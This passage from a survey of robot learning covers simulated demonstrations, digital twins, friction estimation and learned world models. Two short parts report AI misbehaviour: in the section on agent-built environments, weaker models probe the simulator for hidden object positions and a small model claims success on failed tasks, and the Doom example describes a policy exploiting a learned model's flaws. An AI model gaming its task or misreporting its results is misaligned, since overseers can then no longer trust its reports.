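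These results seem to conflict with DemoFoundry's, where adding plain simulated demonstrations to real ones didn't help. This may be because the policies used the data differently. Wang and colleagues mixed both kinds of demonstration in one training set, so the simulated images directly affected the visual features the policy learned. Fang and colleagues processed simulated images in a separate part of the network, which they discarded before training on the real robot.

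In unfamiliar scenes on the bowl-stacking task, a policy trained on simulated and human data needed only 8 real demonstrations to match one trained on 160 real demonstrations alone. Fang and colleagues tested only on tabletops. Their human recordings showed the same tasks from nearly the same viewpoint as the robot's camera, so ordinary internet videos would probably help less.

### Levine's argument against substitutes

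Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that real robot data has no good substitute. He compared the alternatives to sporks, which combine a spoon and a fork but do neither job well. These alternatives include simulators, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that record movements without a robot.

Levine argues that substitute data can become less useful as models improve. Such data helps only if the model carries over what it learns to the real robot, which it does more readily when it treats the substitute and real settings as the same. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so it can learn one behavior for the simulator and another for the real world. Developers can prevent this by hiding the differences from the model, but that also hides information it could have used to do the task. Levine would accept substitutes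 as a supplement to real robot data.

Some readers of Levine's essay found its argument empty because real data is obviously the best to train on. One compared robot learning with tennis, where players build most of their skill in drills and then adjust to real opponents. On this view, the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another reader said that image generation had improved rapidly and that simulations might improve faster than models learn to detect them. This reader suggested testing the claim by training models on increasing shares of synthetic data to see whether performance drops. Levine replied that about half of those who called the essay obvious thought it was obviously right, and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

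DemoFoundry partly tests whether stronger models get less out of substitutes for real data. It makes simulated images more realistic to remove their difference from real ones, so the model doesn't lose any information. With plain simulated images, the large model, π0.5, reached 45% of the success rate it achieved with the same number of real demonstrations, while the small one, Diffusion Policy, reached 25%. If stronger models got less out of substitutes at this scale, π0.5 should have had the lower percentage.

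In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine why robots gain less from simulators than pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot practices in order to fly real passengers, whereas a model trained on several kinds of data just learns to do well on each of them. He compared this with language models, which can make good use of synthetic text after first learning from human text. He expects simulation to become useful for robots, too, once a model has a foundation of real data.

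π0.5 was built partly on real robot data, and in both DemoFoundry and DREAM it made better use of generated demonstrations than smaller models did. Part of that advantage may come from its size and its training on images and text. SimVLA was built without real robot data and still did better than π0.5 in unfamiliar rooms, which suggests that such data isn't necessary. However, SimVLA started from a model trained on real images and text, so it wasn't built from synthetic data alone.

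Levine also told Patel that practicing in a simulator lets a model rehearse and consider alternatives but can't teach it anything new about the world. This is true of facts that nobody put into the simulator, such as how a particular cloth slips. But a robot can also fail because it has never seen a particular combination of things that the simulator does contain, such as a familiar mug in an unfamiliar corner of a kitchen. Such failures were common in SimVLA's tests, and rehearsal helped.

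### Simulation, robots and human video at scale

Supporters of generated data argue that computing power is easier to buy than operators' time. Epoch AI found in mid-2025 that the largest models for handling objects were trained with about 1% of the computing power used for the leading AI models. Many of these smaller models came from companies that also train much larger ones, so access to chips was probably not the obstacle. Epoch AI concluded that scarce data was a key constraint and that overcoming it could bring rapid progress, since the computing power is already available. Joel Jang, who researches learned world models, considers data the main obstacle, ahead of hardware, algorithms and computing power.

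Based on DemoFoundry's figures, matching the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was recording in late 2025 would take about 1,800 H100s running day and night and cost roughly $920,000 a week. Teleoperation at $290 an hour would cost $2.9 million for the same hours. Neither figure includes the cost of inventing enough different tasks and scenes to make 10,000 hours useful. Generalist's wearable devices may well be cheaper than both, because they don't occupy a robot.

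There is also far more real data than generated data. SimVLA's 2,778 hours of generated demonstrations equal less than two days of Generalist's collection at the 2025 rate. Human video is the fastest-growing real source. NVIDIA's mixture for GR00T 2 has about 17 hours of head-camera video for every hour of teleoperation, probably because giving a person a camera is much easier than giving them a robot.

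Generalist's 99% success on some tasks is also well above the best results from generated demonstrations alone. On simple tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded 86% of the time with DemoFoundry's data and in 27 of 30 trials with DREAM's. The tasks differ, and Generalist's policies also practiced on real robots, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

Fang and colleagues compared the sources more directly, on the bowl-stacking task in unfamiliar scenes. They allowed eight hours of human work for each policy and did not count the time the simulator ran in the background. The policy trained on all three sources beat the one trained on real data alone by 45 percentage points. Adding only simulation to the real data gained 10 points, while spending half the time on human recordings instead of teleoperation lost 5. With so few trials, differences of 5 or 10 points could be chance.

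Levine has since put more emphasis on robots that learn while they work. On the podcast Automated, he said the most useful experience is a task slightly beyond what the robot can already do, an idea he borrows from child psychology. A robot at work can fail at such a task, try again and record what happened, including slips and snags that no one thought to simulate. But it must first be good enough for someone to use, and generated demonstrations may be the cheapest way to make it so.

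## Building digital twins of real places and machines

Developers have to build a simulated scene before they can generate demonstrations in it. If the robot will work in one known place, they can copy that place into the simulator. They can now do much of this from ordinary video, although video doesn't capture some properties that affect the robot's work, such as how heavy a drawer is.

### From video to simulator

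Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage2Matter*, start with a short handheld video of the robot's workplace. A program finds the same points, such as the corner of a shelf, in many frames. From the way they shift between frames, it calculates where each point lies and where the camera was. This gives the room's shape but not its size, since a dollhouse and a real house can look the same on video. The researchers therefore lay a board of known size where the robot will stand. They then scale, rotate and shift the reconstruction until the board lines up with the base of a simulated robot. If $p_i$ are points on the reconstructed board and $r_i$ are the matching points on the robot's base, the program looks for the scale $s$, rotation $R$ and shift $d$ that solve

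$$\min_{s,R,d}\;\sum_i \lVert s R\,p_i + d - r_i \rVert^2$$

These points are too sparse to make a picture. Gaussian splatting fills the gaps with a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a length in each of three directions, a rotation, an opacity and a color that can change with the viewing angle, as a steel pot's does. The program projects the blobs onto a flat image and blends the ones that overlap. In training, it starts with rough blobs, renders the scene from a place where the camera stood, compares the result with the real frame pixel by pixel, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Afterward it can render views that nobody filmed, including the view from the robot's camera.

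But a blob has no solid surface, weight or friction, so a simulated gripper would pass straight through a cup made of blobs. Gao and colleagues therefore build every object twice. One version is made of blobs trained only on the pixels that show the object. The other is a closed mesh that a generative model produces from photographs, and the physics engine uses it for collisions. The two versions have to stay aligned, or the policy would see the cup in one place and touch it in another.

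The last step is to align the camera. The researchers attach a patterned board to the robot's arm, photograph it in many positions, and calculate where the head camera sits, so that the arm appears in the same place in real and simulated images. A planner then moves the simulated arm to record a demonstration, and the program pastes the picture of the arm over the rendered blobs.

Gao and colleagues used these recordings to train a vision-language-action model and compared it with the same model trained on real demonstrations. They ran 30 real trials for each row of the table.

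| Task | 50 real demonstrations | 300 demonstrations from the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a banana | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Grasping a croissant | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Pressing a button | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Pushing or pulling an object | 25 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The researchers describe the twin as matching real data, which is fair for the croissant and the button but generous for the banana. Training also took 300 simulated demonstrations per object, compared with 50 real ones. With 50 simulated demonstrations per object, grasping succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 93% for 50 real ones. An experienced operator records about one demonstration a minute, and the twin produces them at about the same rate on one RTX 4090. The 300 simulated demonstrations took about five hours of computing, while the 50 real ones took about 50 minutes to record. As with DREAM, this saves the operator's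 time but not elapsed time, unless the developer adds more GPUs. The researchers ran all the tests in the workspace they had filmed.

### Estimating friction and weight

A video can't show how heavy or slippery objects are, so some systems use guessed values. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction from its appearance. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2026) sets these values by hand or randomizes them.

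The alternative is system identification, which estimates the values from measured motion. Let $x_t$ be the measured position of an object at time $t$, and $\hat{x}_t(\theta)$ the position that the simulator predicts when its parameters have the values $\theta$. System identification chooses

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t(\theta) \rVert^2$$

which is the set of values that makes the total squared error smallest.

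Take a block that leaves a person's hand at 1 meter per second and slides along a level table. Friction slows it at a rate of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.8 meters per second squared, so until it stops the simulator predicts

$$\hat{x}_t(\mu) = t - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu g t^2$$

Suppose a camera shows that the block has moved 8.6, 14.0 and 16.9 centimeters after 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. Without friction, it would have moved 10, 20 and 30 centimeters, so friction has cost it $d_i$ = 1.4, 6.0 and 13.1 centimeters. The model predicts losses of $\mu a_i$, where $a_i = \tfrac{1}{2} g t_i^2$ comes to 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 centimeters. The squared error is smallest at

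$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i}{\sum_i a_i^2} = \frac{702}{2353} \approx 0.30$$

If the developer had guessed 0.5, the simulated block would have stopped after 10 centimeters, while the real one slides 17. A policy that learned to push blocks in that simulator would push too hard.

The block's mass doesn't appear in this calculation. A heavier block meets more friction but also takes more force to slow down, and the two effects cancel, so finding the mass requires measuring a force.

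Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2026), in *ForceTwin*, do this for doors, drawers and ovens. A person opens and closes the door at various speeds, holding it with a gripper that records position and force. The researchers then fit the equation

$$\tau = I\ddot{q} + \mu\,\mathrm{sgn}(\dot{q}) + b\,\dot{q} + m(q,\dot{q})$$

where $\tau$ is the turning force on the door, and $q$, $\dot{q}$ and $\ddot{q}$ are its angle, speed and acceleration. The door's inertia $I$, its constant friction $\mu$ and its damping $b$ come from a least-squares fit like the one for the block, except that none of them may be negative. A small neural network then learns $m$, the part that the other terms can't explain, such as the pull of a hidden door closer.

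To check the result, the researchers let two real doors swing shut and timed them. They did the same in simulation, once with the measured values and once with values estimated by a vision-language model.

| Door and starting angle | Real closing time | Simulated, measured values | Simulated, estimated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal, 45° | 5.6 s | 5.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Metal, 90° | 8.4 s | 8.8 s | 2.5 s |
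| Wood, 45° | 3.7 s | 5.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Wood, 90° | 5.0 s | 6.0 s | 2.4 s |

Doors with estimated values would look just as convincing in a rendered image, but the difference shows when a robot has to open them. Engelbracht and colleagues gave two robots a controller that adds the force the twin predicts. On a sliding door, which has no closing mechanism, the estimated values worked about as well as the measured ones. On an oven and the metal door, robots using the estimated values got less than 5% of the way to the target position, while those using the measured values got 68% to 100% of the way.

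They also trained door-opening policies in the twins. The policy for the wooden door opened the real wooden door in all five trials but failed on the metal door. They didn't compare these policies with ones trained on randomized doors, so it remains unclear whether training on a twin of a specific door works better.

Measuring also takes work, because a person has to handle every object. The values go out of date as soon as someone fills the drawer or adjusts the closer. A digital twin in the strict sense would repeat the fit on live data. That is easier for a wind turbine than for a drawer, which has no sensors. Engelbracht and colleagues suggest using the forces a robot measures as it works, but leave this as an open problem. In *TwinBridge* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, the real robot starts with a trained policy and a way of scoring progress from camera images, both from the twin,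 and then continues learning.

### Replaying and correcting

A developer can find errors in a twin by sending the same recorded motor commands to the real robot and the simulated one, without correcting either along the way. Corrections would hide the errors, as they did when the robotic fish reached its target despite a badly wrong simulator. If the real cup ends up on the shelf and the simulated one on the floor, the twin needs to change.

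*Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent based on GPT-6 Astra for this work. The agent writes the objects' shapes as code, compares its renderings with the video, tests contacts and joints, and fixes what fails. If a recording shows objects moving, the agent also runs simulations with different values for friction or bounciness and keeps the values that fit best. On seven tasks that involved estimating values from video, its estimates were off by 4.2% on average. Asking Claude Opus 5.5 for the values directly gave an error of 25%, and the default settings of the PhysX engine were off by 119%.

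They then tested whether practice in a twin can replace practice on the real robot. For each task, they trained a policy on 60 real demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning, with the same amount of practice in each setting. The tasks were inserting a peg, stacking cups, fitting a gear, wiping a table with a tissue and tightening a bottle cap, with 30 real trials for each.

| Where the policy practiced | Average of five tasks | Fitting the gear |
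|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (demonstrations only) | 53% | 43% |
| On the real robot | 85% | 87% |
| In a twin from *SimFoundry* | 60% | 40% |
| In a twin from PolaRiS, another video-based system | 65% | 60% |
| In a twin from *Real2Worlds2Real* | 91% | 93% |

SimFoundry rebuilt the gears without teeth and with the shafts at the wrong distance, so nothing the policy learned there applied to the real parts. Gu and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves, which may have favored their own. Still, the gear result shows how much can depend on one detail. Their twin's lead over the real robot is small enough to be due to chance, but they offer a plausible explanation, which is that the simulation presented the objects in a wider range of positions for the same amount of practice.

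### Many scenes from one

A policy that practices in an exact copy of one kitchen may learn to work only in that kitchen, so developers use a twin as a starting point for variations. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), from the AI company World Labs, describes the approach of SceniX, a simulation company that had joined World Labs a week earlier. SceniX's engineers capture the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations, then check the reconstruction by replaying actions. They turn one real task into thousands of simulated ones by varying the appearance, the arrangement of objects, the clutter, the physics, the robot's starting position and the camera angle.

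World Labs reports that policies trained this way, without any real-world data, ran on real robots for an hour each with no failure or human help. The five tasks were routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging and unplugging cables, moving test tubes, and picking single markers and single pencils out of a pile. The cable tasks are the most impressive, since cables bend and stay in contact with things. But World Labs doesn't give the number of attempts for these runs, and one hour without failure per task can't establish a failure rate. The company also presents this kind of transfer across different robots and tasks as a first, though a month earlier Ranawaka and colleagues had reported success rates of 99% and 100% on two different robots, each on its best task, for policies also trained on simulated demonstrations of the task.

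SimFoundry can vary a scene by replacing objects with others that serve the same purpose, rearranging them, or proposing new tasks with the same objects. Adding replacement objects raised success at putting a pot on a stove by 50 percentage points when the real pots were unfamiliar. Rearranging objects helped less, raising success from 0% to 16% on rearranged versions of a task that involved storing a marker.

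Gu and colleagues tested the effects of scene variety and number of demonstrations separately. They spread 1,000 simulated demonstrations over 10 to 1,000 versions of a cup-stacking scene, and success in 100 unfamiliar scenes kept rising with the number of versions. Success was higher with one demonstration in each of 1,000 scenes than with 100 in each of 10. When they instead added demonstrations in a fixed set of scenes, success rose and then leveled off.

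Real data is still needed, even with variation. With SimFoundry, adding a small number of real demonstrations raised success at the marker task from 60% to 92%. In *DEXTERA* (2026), which builds twins for robot hands from a single photograph, training on simulated and real data together raised average success on real robots from 29% to 62%. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) lists differences from reality that remain even in photorealistic twins, including shadows, the camera's response to light, calibration errors and objects that block the view.

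### The labor of building scenes

If variety matters this much, the number of scenes limits progress, and building scenes has been slow. *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) compares the sizes of collections that people built largely by hand. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks, LIBERO 130 and RoboCasa365 365. Training sets for coding models contain hundreds of thousands of tasks, because developers can automatically extract them, along with existing tests, from public code.

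Software has reduced the work needed to build each scene. SimFoundry takes about five minutes of computing per object, and a person can spend another three minutes per object to make the shapes more accurate. A kitchen with 20 objects would take 100 minutes of computing, plus an hour of a person's time if they refined every shape. Gu and colleagues' agent used 28.1 million tokens to build a scene for cutting a lemon, and 13.9 million after it had saved procedures from related tasks.

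Liu and colleagues used coding agents to build 10,807 environments, nearly 30 times the number of tasks in RoboCasa365. They started from videos in existing robot datasets and removed near-duplicates. For each remaining video, an agent wrote an instruction for the task and estimated the objects' outlines and distances. It then assembled a similar scene, mostly from a library of ready-made objects, so the results are closer to digital cousins than to twins. The agent also wrote a program that performs the task and a verifier that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

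A second agent then made three checks:

1. It compared the scene with the video to see whether the task, the layout and the outcome matched.
2. It reset the scene and ran the first agent's program again to confirm that the task could still be done.
3. It tested the verifier with failed attempts and with unusual but valid solutions. This check looked in particular for successes that relied on objects passing through each other, jumping from place to place or being in the right position only for a moment.

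An environment that failed any check went back to the first agent with a description of the problem. DemoFoundry's agent cost about $9 per task, and at that rate a collection of this size would cost about $100,000.

The environments are meant for language models that control a robot by writing code. The model receives camera images and joint positions, and the simulation pauses until it responds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 85.8% of the 500 tasks that Liu and colleagues set aside for testing, and the best open model solved 10%. Weaker models tried to get around the task in 11.4% of their attempts, for example by searching the web for solutions or probing the simulator for hidden object positions, but none of these models found anything useful.

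They then recorded GPT-6 Astra working in the training environments and used about 17,000 of these recordings to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. Training took about 1,500 H100-hours, or $4,500 at $3 an hour. The model's success rate on the 500 test tasks rose from 0.8% to 21.2%. It rose from 2% to 40.5% with one arm but only from 0% to 8.3% with two, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to the small model's poor judgment of distances in images.

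In the tasks it newly solved, the trained model first worked out the geometry of the arm, then moved in small steps, looked at the result of each step and checked the final position before stopping. Before training, it rarely worked out the geometry and often reported success on tasks it had failed. This approach is general, which may be why the trained model also completed some tasks in three other simulators where the original had failed every time. But the comparison is between no training and training on the whole collection, so it doesn't show how much the large number of environments contributed.

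The evidence from real robots is limited. The trained model used a real arm to draw a logo on a whiteboard, a task that wasn't in its training data. Drawing requires the right pen pressure but not grasping, the step at which the weaker models failed most often in simulation.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their environments don't reproduce objects such as microwave doors well, because a video doesn't show the resistance of a latch or the friction in a hinge. Agents can now build thousands of scenes from recordings, but someone still has to measure these forces on the real object.

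## World models that learn to simulate from data

A developer who can't measure a latch or write equations for a towel can instead train a neural network on recordings of them. This network, called a world model, learns how the towel tends to bend, so nobody has to enter its stiffness. But the resulting simulator is reliable only in situations similar to the recorded ones.

### Predicting the next state

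Suppose a person steers a two-armed robot while it folds a towel, and a computer records the camera footage and the motor commands. Each moment of the recording becomes a training example. The network receives the last few moments and the next command, and predicts the moment that follows. Training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the recording.

Most of what a camera records doesn't matter for the task, so many systems first compress each observation $o_t$ into a smaller hidden state $z_t$ and make their predictions there:

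$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = F(z_{t-H}, \dots, z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = D(\hat z_{t+1})$$

The encoder $E$ compresses camera images into hidden states, $F$ predicts the next hidden state from the recent ones and the action $a_t$, and the decoder $D$ turns the prediction back into an image.

Wang, Chou and colleagues describe one such system, the 3D World Simulator, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026). Five cameras measure color and distance to produce a cloud of up to 300,000 colored points. The encoder compresses the cloud into a grid of 32 by 16 by 32 cells that covers a space about half a meter wide and stores eight numbers per cell. $F$ takes the five latest grids and the robot's command and predicts the next grid. The decoder produces soft blobs like those in Gaussian splatting, so the program can render the scene from any angle.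 The decoder also predicts the readings of touch sensors on the robot's fingertips. Training on one RTX 5090 took about 16 hours for the encoder and decoder and another 16 for $F$.

This simulator gives a single prediction for each command. That is fast, but a cup on the edge of a shelf may fall either way, and a network trained to minimize its average error tends to predict a blur between the two. Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, allows for chance. As *DreamTest* (2026) explains, its hidden state has a memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$, which two networks estimate:

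$$\text{posterior: } z_t \sim q(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \text{prior: } z_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Only the posterior uses the current observation. Training pulls the prior toward the posterior, and afterward the prior can run the model forward without any observations.

### Recovering the actions that a video lacks

Most video comes without motor commands. A network trained on such video learns what usually happens next, which is different from what would happen if the robot did something else. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on its newest family of world models, NVIDIA reconstructs the missing actions from motion. If $T_t$ is the position and orientation of a hand, gripper, car or camera at time $t$, the action is the change since the previous moment:

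$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\,T_t$$

This definition let NVIDIA pool 61,300 hours of recordings from different sources. Of these, 41,300 hours show people's hands filmed from head cameras, 10,000 show driving and 5,400 show robots. The other 4,600 hours are ordinary videos for which software estimated the camera's path, and NVIDIA discarded clips with unreliable estimates. The robot recordings include failed attempts, so the model also has examples of a grasp going wrong.

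NVIDIA trained one network, Cosmos 3, to predict video from actions, infer actions from video (inverse dynamics), and generate both together. After further training on driving data, it reconstructed a car's path from six-second clips with an error of about 0.9 meters. Depth Anything 3, a general model without that training, had an error of 9.3 meters.

In 2024, Google DeepMind used another method, which doesn't need positions, to train the first Genie world model on videos of platform games. One network receives two successive frames and outputs one of eight codes. A second network is trained to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so training pushes them to represent whatever best explains the change between frames, such as a jump or a step to the left. A few labeled examples are then enough to match the codes to buttons.

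Inverse dynamics also works on generated video. In *DreamGen*, Joel Jang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video model on recordings of a humanoid doing a single pick-and-place task. They prompted it for videos of the same robot doing other things, inferred the actions in them, and trained a policy on the videos and actions. The real robot could then perform 22 new behaviors, although it failed more often than it succeeded.

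### Practicing inside the model

*From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a guide to the field, traces world models in reinforcement learning to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2018 that an agent learn a simulator of its surroundings. Dreamer made this into a general training method, known as learning in imagination, which repeats five steps:

1. The robot acts, and a computer stores the observations, actions and rewards.
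2. Training updates the world model on the stored experience.
3. The program picks a stored moment and runs the world model forward from it, typically for 15 steps. The policy supplies the actions, and the model predicts the hidden states and rewards.
4. A critic estimates the reward that would follow, and training makes the actions with good totals more likely.
5. The improved policy goes back to the robot.

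A run of successive predictions, as in step 3, is a rollout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula that combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $V$ the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ the discount. The target uses one predicted reward and the critic's estimate of the rest when $\lambda = 0$, and every predicted reward, with the critic's estimate only after the last step, when $\lambda = 1$. The textbook's code uses 0.95, close to the $\lambda = 1$ case. Because the policy works from hidden states, the computer doesn't have to generate images during practice.

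The method needs little real experience. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues used Dreamer to train a real four-legged robot without a physics engine. Within an hour, the robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. This efficiency matters less for walking, where a physics engine can easily generate plenty of experience, than for tasks that no engine simulates well.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) dropped steps 1 and 5 for Dreamer 4. They trained a world model with two billion weights on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, and the policy then practiced inside the model without playing the game itself. The model generates 21 frames a second and bases each on the previous 9.6 seconds. When a person played inside it with a mouse and keyboard, it correctly simulated 14 of 16 tasks, such as placing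 blocks in a given shape.

Dreamer 4's policy first learned to imitate the recorded players, then improved with practice, most at the harder stages of the search for a diamond. It was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings, though it rarely succeeded. Minecraft is a favorable case because the recordings contain every key press and the game's physics is a simple program.

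### Genie 4, Cosmos 3 and the 3D World Simulator

World models that generate scenes for robots and people differ greatly in what they were trained on and what they respond to.

| System | Trained on | Responds to | Length of a run | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 (September 2025) | Recorded Minecraft play | Mouse and keyboard | Uses the last 9.6 seconds | 21 frames a second |
| Cosmos 3 (June 2026) | 20 trillion tokens of images, video, sound, text and actions | Text, images, video, actions | Up to 300 frames at high resolution | – |
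| Genie 4 (October 2026) | – | Text and a user's movements | Consistent for up to two minutes | Real time |
| 3D World Simulator (November 2026) | About two hours of robot recordings per task | Robot commands | 200 steps in tests | 50 steps a second |

Genie 4 lets a user move through a photorealistic scene and change it by typing. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* (2026) reports that it stays consistent for twice as long as Genie 3, which the article puts at one minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, had announced "a few minutes". Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, warns that details and objects drift as a session goes on and that the model can't reproduce real places exactly, which rules it out as a digital twin.

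In DeepMind's robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan and Genie 4 rendered each step from a caption. This could help check a plan before a robot tries it. But a caption doesn't contain joint angles, so a policy can't practice precise movements this way.

Cosmos 3 is far larger than the 3D World Simulator. Its training data includes nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). NVIDIA turned a smaller version into a robot policy by training it further on 350 hours of recordings from one type of robot arm. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 39.7% of attempts when given specific instructions, compared with 28.1% for π0.5. A version that skipped the training stage with the 61,300 hours of action data reached 30.2%.

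NVIDIA also entered the policy in RoboArena, where people run two unnamed policies on a real robot and choose the better one. On May 30, 2026, NVIDIA's policy ranked first with a rating of 1,870, ahead of a policy rated 1,785. But its rating came from only 20 comparisons and had a standard deviation of 122, so the lead may be due to chance. These results suggest that learning to predict video is good preparation for controlling a robot. They don't test Cosmos 3 as a simulator, because the policy never practiced inside it.

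Wang, Chou and colleagues ran that kind of test on three tasks: inserting a plug into a socket, folding a cloth and pushing a T-shaped block into place. For each task they collected 100 demonstrations on the real robot and 100 inside the 3D World Simulator, trained four types of policy on each set, and ran them all on the real robot. They report that the two sets gave comparable success rates on average. In the plug task, where the robot's hand hides the socket, policies trained on simulated images and touch did much better than policies trained on real images alone. In the block task, policies trained on simulated data did slightly worse than those trained on real data. The researchers attribute this to the camera angle, which they chose because the world model had never been trained on it.

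The savings are smaller than this suggests. The world model needed about 200 real episodes for each task, twice the number of real demonstrations it replaced. It is worth building only if the developer keeps using it, for example to make many more demonstrations, try new camera angles or compare policies. It is also slower than a physics engine. On the same type of graphics card, the simulated humanoid in *BiGym 2.0* ran at least four times as fast, even with cameras on.

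Results from a larger version suggest that each task could require fewer resources. The researchers trained it on Deform360, which contains 215 hours of recordings of 198 everyday objects. Its predicted shapes were off by an average of 9.6 millimeters for objects it had been trained on and 12.1 millimeters for unfamiliar ones. A planning program could use the model to move a real cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy sloth toward target shapes, with an arm that wasn't in the recordings.

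### How errors grow over a rollout

After its first step, a world model works from its own predictions. If $e_t$ is the error in the predicted position of a cup at step $t$, each further step adds a new error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the old one by some factor $L$:

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \ne 1)$$

If a world model adds a new error of 0.1 millimeters at each step and old errors neither grow nor shrink ($L = 1$), the total error after 200 steps is at most 2 centimeters. If old errors grow by 2% per step, the limit is 26 centimeters. If they shrink by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 2 millimeters. The growth factor $L$ depends partly on the situation. Small errors don't change where a cup ends up when it is settling into a holder, but they do when it is balanced on an edge.

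Training can reduce the factor too. A network that has only received real observations as input has never had to deal with its own slightly wrong ones. Wang, Chou and colleagues therefore feed predictions back in during training, for a number of steps $K$ that they gradually raise, and add up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{k-1}\,\lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_{t+k}\rVert^2, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

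They also add random noise to the earlier states so that the network learns to recover from flawed input. Over 200-step rollouts, its predicted shapes were on average about a quarter closer to the real ones than the best competing model's.

Storing more history doesn't necessarily help. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) compares agents that explore grid worlds for 512 steps, some storing the true frames and others the world model's own predictions. One method of fitting more history into the same amount of memory helped only the agents that stored true frames.

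### Convincing pictures of wrong physics

A person watching a generated video may not notice that the fingertips' contact with an object is wrong. The arm and the background fill most of the picture, and a network can predict both very well while getting the few pixels around the fingertips wrong.

*WorldOracle* (2026) gives seven world models the starting images and robot commands from a real recording, then compares their predictions with what actually happened. Some predictions looked plausible and reproduced the arm's motion accurately but got the object's motion or the outcome wrong. Such errors matter more for training than a blurry background does. If a video shows a cup lifted by a grip that would really have dropped it, a policy trained on that video learns the wrong grip. Models that did well over a short time didn't reliably do well over a longer one.

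Tests of physical accuracy give much lower scores than tests of general quality. In one of NVIDIA's evaluations, people answered yes-or-no questions about generated videos, such as whether a video followed the instruction and obeyed physical laws. Cosmos 3 scored 89.6 when it started from an image, and real videos scored 94.4. Physics-IQ instead compares predictions with what actually happened in 396 filmed scenes involving solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnets. The model receives the beginning of a scene and generates the next five seconds. A score of 100 means the prediction matches the film as closely as two films of the same event match each other.

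Cosmos 3 scored 43.8 from a single image and 59.7 from three seconds of video, which show how things are already moving. Generating several predictions and letting another model choose the most plausible raised these scores to 48.9 and 63.4. Cosmos 3 may have lost some points without making an error, because a single image often leaves open which way an object will move. Three seconds of video remove much of that uncertainty, but the score was still far below 100.

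*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring whether a video obeys a physical relationship, without comparing it with a film. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100 across 40 tasks. Results on robot scenes are similar. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 models on 300 scenes and found none consistently plausible in fine detail. *RoboProbe* (2026) reports that current generators often produce implausible interactions. Its five automatic measures ranked five generators in the same order as human judges did. Such measures could help discard bad videos before a policy trains on them.

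### Policies that exploit the model, and short rollouts

Reinforcement learning exploits errors in a learned simulator as readily as it exploits bugs in a physics engine. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy to dodge fireballs in a scene from the video game Doom, entirely inside a learned model of the game. Its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. With the model's randomness set low, the policy survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 that random moves achieved. It had learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing.

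With more randomness, the policy survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. The added randomness left the policy less to exploit in the model, much as domain randomization does in a physics engine. Raising it further made the simulated game too hard to learn well, and the score in the real game fell.

The other common protection is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Michael Janner, Justin Fu and colleagues started each rollout from a state the agent had actually visited and ran the model for only a few steps. In the example with 2% growth, stopping at 15 steps limits the error to 1.7 millimeters instead of 26 centimeters. The policy also has far fewer steps in which to reach a situation that exists only in the model. On one simulated four-legged robot, their method needed 300,000 steps of experience to match what a standard algorithm learned from 3 million.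 Dreamer also keeps its rollouts short, running 15 steps from stored moments.

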